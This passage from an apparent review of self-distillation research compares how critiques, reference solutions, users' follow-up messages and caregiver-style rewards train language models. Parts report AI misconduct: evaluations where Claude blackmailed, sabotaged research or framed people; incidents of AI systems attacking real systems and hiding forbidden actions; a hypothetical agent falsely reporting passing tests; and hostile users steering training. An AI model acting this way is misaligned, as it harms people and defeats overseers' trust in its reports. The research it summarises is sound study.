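Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found another way this training can go wrong. A model that has the solution in its context doesn't need to hesitate. On 100 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" about 183 times per answer when it worked alone and about 9 times when it had a full solution. Its answers were also a seventh as long when it had the solution.

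To test whether this matters, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written while shown the solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 20.2%, compared with a fall to 51.0% after fine-tuning on 800 correct answers it had written without seeing the solutions. All the training answers were correct, so the damage must have come from how the model had reached them. It had learned to write as if it already had the answer, so it stopped checking its work even when it had no answer to rely on. SDPO with full solutions lowered the same model's AIME performance by about 40%.

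Hübotter and colleagues had presented shorter answers as an advantage. In their chemistry example, the model trained with GRPO wrote "Wait" 25 times, repeated itself and chose the wrong option, while the model trained with SDPO answered correctly in one-seventh of the length. Both findings can be right, because less hesitation may help with multiple-choice questions in a familiar subject but do harm on unfamiliar mathematics problems, where the first idea is often wrong. The mathematics failures do not seem to be due to one team's settings, since *STEPS* (2026) reports falling scores and shorter answers after trials of SDPO and a related method in more than 12 configurations.

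The feedback in these mathematics experiments was mostly a full solution, which is quite different from a step-by-step critique or a developer's complaint. Kim and colleagues found that the feedback did less harm when the solution omitted its detailed reasoning. A message that only points out a fault reveals even less of the solution, so it might do even less harm, but that needs testing.

It is also unclear whether the solutions taught the models anything. Adhinarta and colleagues tested a related method in which the model that sets the training target sees a reference solution and reasons at length before answering. Qwen3-8B averaged 63.1% on three mathematics competitions before training, and afterwards averaged 65.0% when trained with the right solutions, 65.3% with no solutions and 65.1% with solutions to different problems. So the gain did not depend on the content of the solutions.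 When they tested the trained models with long reasoning switched off, most of the improvement came from copying the reasoning style.

Agents pose a further complication because their actions determine what they read next. Yang, Meng and Wen (2026), in *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, trained a small agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The feedback was a successful attempt at the same question. The agent did better with this attempt in its context, but the basic training method did not produce a lasting improvement without it. The agent's reasoning and searches fell into stock patterns that looked varied but had little to do with the question. The method failed partly because the training target kept shifting as the model's weights changed. When Yang and colleagues used a slowly updated copy of the model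 to set the target, performance dipped at first and then improved.

### Learning from what users type next

Developers seldom write critiques for training, but a user's next message often contains one. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies SDPO to these messages. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and asks for a "YES" or "NO". The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." SDPO then adds the complaint to the context and recalculates the probability of each token in the reply. The words after "YES" become less likely, so training discourages them. Nobody has to label the message as a complaint or turn it into a reward.

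The training data came from 14,000 real conversations with earlier chatbots, in which users sent another message after about 50,000 of the chatbots' replies. An earlier project had selected the conversations for signs of feedback, such as dissatisfaction or requests for a correction. The table gives the scores before and after training for two of the four models.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
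| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 → 51.9 | 37.9 → 46.1 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 → 85.0 | 81.9 → 83.2 |
| ArenaHard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 → 15.5 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 → 16.2 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 → 63.3 | 58.1 → 58.0 |

Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests. Qwen3-4B got much better at general requests but worse at mathematics and coding. Two versions of Olmo-3-7B mostly gained a point or less. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen conversations instead of the selected ones, most of its gains shrank and its mathematics and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

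Apart from the one on AlpacaEval, these improvements are small, but they were measured on standard tests rather than the training conversations, so they are better evidence of general learning than the original LiveCodeBench result. Imitation of the chatbots can't explain them, because fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the same replies halved its AlpacaEval score, to 18.9. The comparison still doesn't show how much the users' words contributed. Training the same models with each reply paired with a message from a different conversation would help show this, and is especially needed because wrong solutions worked as well as right ones in the mathematics experiment.

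The method can also adapt a model to one person. A simulated user who preferred short, casual and simple summaries responded to those written by Qwen3-4B, and the method updated the model's weights during the exchanges. After 50 exchanges, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the summaries, so a real person might see less improvement.

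### Unrelated and hostile messages

Many follow-up messages have nothing to do with the previous reply. After the model drafts an email, for example, the user may ask for the product of 27 and 4. This question hardly changes how likely the model would have been to write the same email, so the scores are close to zero and the weights barely change. In the examples that Kleine Buening and colleagues show, most irrelevant messages therefore have little effect, even without a separate filter. Some changes of subject produced slightly positive scores, as if the user had mildly approved of the reply.

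The method has no such protection against hostile messages, because they do concern the reply. If a user repeatedly pushes for evasive or dangerous answers and the model complies, the scores favor those answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish harmful feedback from harmless feedback. They suggest adding principles for interpreting user messages to the model's context, but they don't test this.

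An honest mistake could have the same effect. If a developer wrongly complains that the agent never ran the tests, a model that accepts the complaint will assign a lower probability to its true report. Training would then make the model less likely to report a real test run. SDPO does not check whether the user is right, so it can reject false corrections only as well as the model already does when it reads them.

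## Which kinds of written feedback work best in training?

Self-distillation trains a model to respond without feedback as it would have responded with feedback in its context, so what it learns depends on what the feedback contains. Developers have tried error messages, worked solutions, critiques and users' complaints, but have rarely compared them on the same model and the same problems. In the few comparisons so far, critiques have worked better than bare verdicts. In one small experiment, a critique that followed the model's own steps also worked better than a ready-made solution, though the reason has more to do with the training method than with teaching.

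### A critique or a verdict

In the simplest comparison, Song and colleagues replaced the larger model's critique in their two-turn training with one sentence telling the model being trained whether its first answer was correct. A correct first answer normally ended the exchange, so the sentence would nearly always have been "Your previous answer was incorrect". That is little more than a request to try again, which makes this condition a rough no-feedback baseline for training.

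On both Knights and Knaves and competition mathematics, self-distillation worked better with critiques than with the verdict, for first answers as well as revisions. Training with two-turn rewards also worked better with critiques, except that first answers on Knights and Knaves were about the same with either message. This exception fits the paper's argument that two-turn rewards mostly teach a model to revise.

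The paper presents this comparison as curves, without final figures. It also tests only the two extremes. A message that named only the faulty step might have worked nearly as well as the full critique.

Critiques also helped with writing, where no program can check the answer. A language model rated stories from 1 to 10. The untrained model scored 4.20, the model trained on rewards alone scored 6.83, and the self-distilled model scored 8.80. Feedback Descent, which uses feedback to improve text without changing the weights, reached 8.25. But on other kinds of writing, Feedback Descent scored 5.30, below the untrained model's 5.71, while the self-distilled model scored 6.71. Changing the weights seems to have taught the model something that applied beyond stories, although model judges can be swayed by style.

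A score may add little to a written critique. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a small model learned to grade answers the way an expert grader did. It learned as much from the grader's written comments alone as from the comments, the deliberation and the score together. The scores made no difference here, whereas in Butler's experiment marks stopped pupils from benefiting from comments.

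### Someone else's solution or the model's own steps

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared three training signals for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that solved mathematics problems in numbered steps. The first was reward-only GRPO. The other two used self-distillation with identical settings and differed only in the text in the context, which was either a reference solution or a critique of the model's answer by QwQ-32B, a much larger model that the training left unchanged.

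The critic also saw the reference solution. When an answer was wrong, the critic was told to repeat the correct steps up to the first mistake, replace the wrong step with a correct one, and finish the problem in the model's own notation. The critique and the reference solution therefore both contained a complete correct solution, and differed mainly in that the critique followed the model's own route to the answer.

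After training, each model attempted 30 new problems 12 times.

| Training signal | Average accuracy | Most common answer was right | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 19.7% | 8 of 30 problems | 23 of 30 problems |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 13 of 30 problems | 26 of 30 problems |
| Critique of the model's steps | 35.8% | 17 of 30 problems | 27 of 30 problems |

The critique did best on all three measures. Its advantage over the reference solution was larger when measured by the accuracy of the model's most common answer than by the share of problems solved at least once, which suggests the critique made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve.

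### How a correct solution can penalize correct steps

Self-distillation scores each token by how much the feedback raises or lowers its probability. That works well if the feedback changes the probabilities only where the model went wrong. A reference solution changes them almost everywhere, because its wording usually differs from the model's even when the derivation is the same.

Suppose the model is solving 3*x* + 5 = 26 and writes "So 3*x* = 21", while the reference solution reads "Subtracting 5 from both sides gives 3*x* = 21". With the reference solution in its context, the model is less likely to start the line with "So". If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the word's score is ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5) ≈ −0.9, and training discourages the word even though nothing was wrong with it.

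A critique that repeats "So 3*x* = 21" might raise the probability of that step to 0.9, for a score of about +0.6. If the model then writes "*x* = 8" where the critique has "*x* = 7", the probability of "8" might fall from 0.7 to 0.05, for a score of about −2.6. Training now favors the correct step and discourages only the mistake.

Kara and Ersoy plotted the scores for individual answers. With a reference solution in the context, even a fully correct answer got negative scores nearly throughout. When the context contained a critique instead, the correct steps got positive scores, and the sharply negative scores came right after the mistake. This resembles rewarding each step separately, which usually requires a person to label the steps or a second model to judge them.

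The unearned confidence that Kim and colleagues traced to full solutions can't easily explain the difference, because the critiques contained full solutions as well.

### Why the critic repeats correct steps word for word

How the critic quoted mattered a good deal. Kara and Ersoy describe how three ways of writing the critique affected the scores.

- The critic wrote only that the work was correct, without repeating it. The correct steps got negative scores, much as they did with a reference solution, because nothing in the context kept the model to its original wording.
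- The critic quoted the whole attempt, including the wrong step, and then added a correction. Nearly all the scores were positive, so training would have reinforced the mistake.
- The critic repeated the steps before the mistake, left out the wrong step and wrote the right one in its place. The correct steps got positive scores and the mistake got strongly negative ones.

Their explanation is that the model copies from the critique. Language models contain components called induction heads, which match the current text to a similar earlier passage and make whatever followed that passage more likely to come next. If the critique contains the wrong step, these components make the model more likely to repeat it, and a correction later in the critique doesn't prevent this. Putting the correct step in that position makes the model more likely to produce it instead.

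This is a hypothesis, and the experiment did not include a test of the model's internals. It is consistent with the copying of failed tool calls in *Feedback That Backfires*. Hübotter and colleagues had also noticed that including the model's own attempt in the context biased it toward that attempt. The evidence for the three ways of quoting is weaker than for the main result because it comes from plots of single answers, not from accuracy after training on each kind of critique.

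The method also needs an attempt that is good enough to build on. When the model rambled, guessed at values and reached the length limit, the critic had to rewrite most of the solution, and the scores were similar to those from using a reference solution.

For the coding agent that never ran its tests, a critique written this way would repeat the correct commands and give a test command in place of the false sentence "All tests pass". The false claim should be left out only when the text sets a training target. In an ordinary conversation, the developer usually has to quote the claim so the agent can tell which one is meant.

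### How far to trust 35.8%

The lead over the reference solution is 19 more correct answers out of 360, and the 360 answers cover only 30 problems. A few problems that happened to suit one model could produce that gap. The training set was also small, with 282 problems, and the model, with 1.7 billion weights, is tiny by current standards.

Kara and Ersoy also saved each model at several points in training and reported its best score on the test problems, choosing the best point separately for each measure. Taking the highest of several noisy scores makes every method look better than it is and can change the gaps between them. They acknowledge that a fair comparison needs a separate set of problems for choosing when to stop training.

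The 16-point lead over reward-only training is less likely to be luck. But the researchers deliberately used problems that the model solved fewer than 5 times in 16, where they expected self-distillation to have the advantage. Reward-only training might do relatively better on easier problems.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, supports part of the conclusion. It rates the final answer alone as the least useful thing to put in the context, and something between an answer and a full derivation as the most useful. In one experiment it describes, a weaker model trained by a stronger one scored 63.0 on a broad exam when the stronger model had no extra information, 59.5 when it had the final answer, and 71.3 when it had hints that described each step without carrying it out. Those hints did not respond to anyone's mistakes, so the result is better evidence that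 the form of the information matters than that critiques in particular work.

Critiques also take more work to produce than reference solutions, which a developer can reuse in every training run. Each critique fits only the attempt it was written for, and the critic has to be capable. Having the model criticize itself avoids the need for a separate critic. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) compared feedback from GPT-5 mini with feedback that the model in training wrote about its own answers, sometimes with access to the correct answer. At the best settings, the self-written feedback could teach the model as much as the best ordinary fine-tuning, without making it forget earlier skills. The results differed between tasks. In chemistry, both kinds of feedback worked best when the copy of the model that set the training target stayed fixed. When that copy changed fastest, accuracy fell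 below that of the untrained model.

### Parents' responses as a training signal

*Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) took its kinds of feedback from research on children. Parents rarely correct a small child's grammar outright, but they respond in other ways that might tell the child whether a sentence worked. The study tested several of these responses separately, which nobody could do with real children because every child receives all of them.

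They first trained very small language models on up to 10 million words that adults had said to children. Then, for each kind of response, they trained a reward model on recorded conversations to predict how strongly an adult would respond in that way to a child's sentence. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language models to produce sentences that earned a high reward. The table shows how each reward changed the estimated probability that a sentence was grammatical.

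| What the reward was based on | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| The adult reuses the child's sentence structure | +7.7 points | +6.0 points |
| The adult does not need to ask "What?" or "Huh?" | +5.0 points | +3.1 points |
| The adult acknowledges the sentence ("Okay", "Yeah") | +1.7 points | +1.7 points |
| The adult responds warmly | −3.8 points | −3.1 points |
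| The adult's reply stays close to the child's meaning | −9.2 points | −6.1 points |

The gains from acknowledgments were too small to distinguish from chance. Reusing the child's structure probably worked because adults speak grammatically, so they mostly reuse correct structures. When a child says "I eat" and the parent replies "Mommy eats too", the shared pattern earns a reward even though the parent isn't trying to teach grammar.

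Liu and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the worst result, though they did not test it. When a child makes a mistake, a parent often repeats the sentence correctly. Because the correction stays very close to the child's meaning, the reward model would treat a corrected sentence as a success. Children in the French immersion classes could mistake the same kind of restatement for approval.

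The drop after warm responses only superficially resembles the weak effects of praise on people. Praise is supposed to distract people from the task, but these models received only a numerical reward, which was higher for sentences adults tend to respond to warmly. Adults mostly respond to what a child means, so the reward contained little information about grammar. It also led the models to write longer sentences, which may have left more room for mistakes, although the estimates in the table account for length.

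None of the five rewards reliably improved results on tests in which a model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. A reward aimed directly at grammatical errors did improve them, so the method was capable of working. The five rewards seem to have made the models more likely to produce safe sentences such as "he is a turtle" without teaching them grammar that they could apply elsewhere. The study used human categories of response, but each response reached the model as a single number, without the words that distinguish one category from another. It therefore can't show whether a model would learn more from reading "What?" or "Mommy eats too".

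### Reasons carried over better than examples

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested whether training on explanations could stop serious misconduct in a much larger model. The tests placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

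The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations, which lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then had a model write the example responses with temporary instructions to think carefully about its ethical obligations, and removed the instructions before training. In the new responses, the AI still declined to misbehave but also discussed why. Training on the best set of these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much text lowered it to about 1%.

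In another set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model had no tools to misuse and nothing to gain. Training on 3 million tokens of these examples lowered the rate to about 1% (given as zero in the introduction). Matching that result with examples that resembled the tests took about 85 million tokens.

The two kinds of training differed more clearly on a broader automated audit, where training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehavior and the model trained on advice did best overall. A company that looked only at the original tests would have thought the narrow training had solved the problem. Training on documents about how Claude should behave, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, also improved behavior in situations unlike the training material. In another experiment, it lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

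All this is instruction rather than corrective feedback, because the model did not blackmail anyone during training and then receive an explanation of what was wrong. The closest step to correction came while the researchers were preparing the advice, when Claude drafted a response, compared it with the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles, and rewrote it. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehavior after training was 19%, almost as high as before. Much of the benefit therefore came from the revised answers, so the method resembles fine-tuning on revisions, except that the revisions are based on general principles instead of a critique of one mistake.

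The experiment gives some support for including the reason for a correction in training examples, such as "because I merge the code on the strength of your report". It provides little evidence about the effect of adding one such sentence to a conversation, so it doesn't show that a correction should always include its reason.

Giving reasons does not guarantee that training will carry over, either. Seven months later, in the December 2026 post *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The post also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The two accounts are compatible. The earlier one showed that some training carried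 over to certain tests in older models, but its results for the test-like examples show the same failure that Lindsey describes. Anthropic's more recent experience suggests that the favorable result was not typical.

### Is this how elaborated feedback works in people?

The result with Claude resembles Wisniewski and colleagues' conclusion about the value of explaining mistakes to students, but the model learns very differently from a student. A student who hears an explanation has to work out how it applies to her own work, whereas training adjusted the model's weights to reproduce thousands of responses that contained good reasoning. This is closer to extended practice in giving reasons than to hearing an explanation.

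A more surprising difference from people is that the step-by-step critique helped the small model more than the reference solution did. For the adults in Asher and colleagues' experiment, an explanation of their own error did not reliably help more than the correct equation alone. People may not need a solution to match their wording, because someone who wrote "So" can see that "Subtracting 5 from both sides" describes the same step. Self-distillation treats the difference in wording as something to correct. The critique avoids this problem, which explains part of its advantage.

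The best critique for training repeats the correct work and changes only what is wrong. Training uses every token, and the copied lines help preserve the correct steps. This would be rather poor feedback for a student, who would waste time on the copied lines and might not read them all.

The advantage of a critique over a verdict looks more like a real similarity between students and models. A student who can't find her mistake and a model that fails every attempt both lack information that "incorrect" doesn't supply. But an ordinary user who is no better at the task than the model may have much less to teach it than the far larger model that wrote Llama's critiques.
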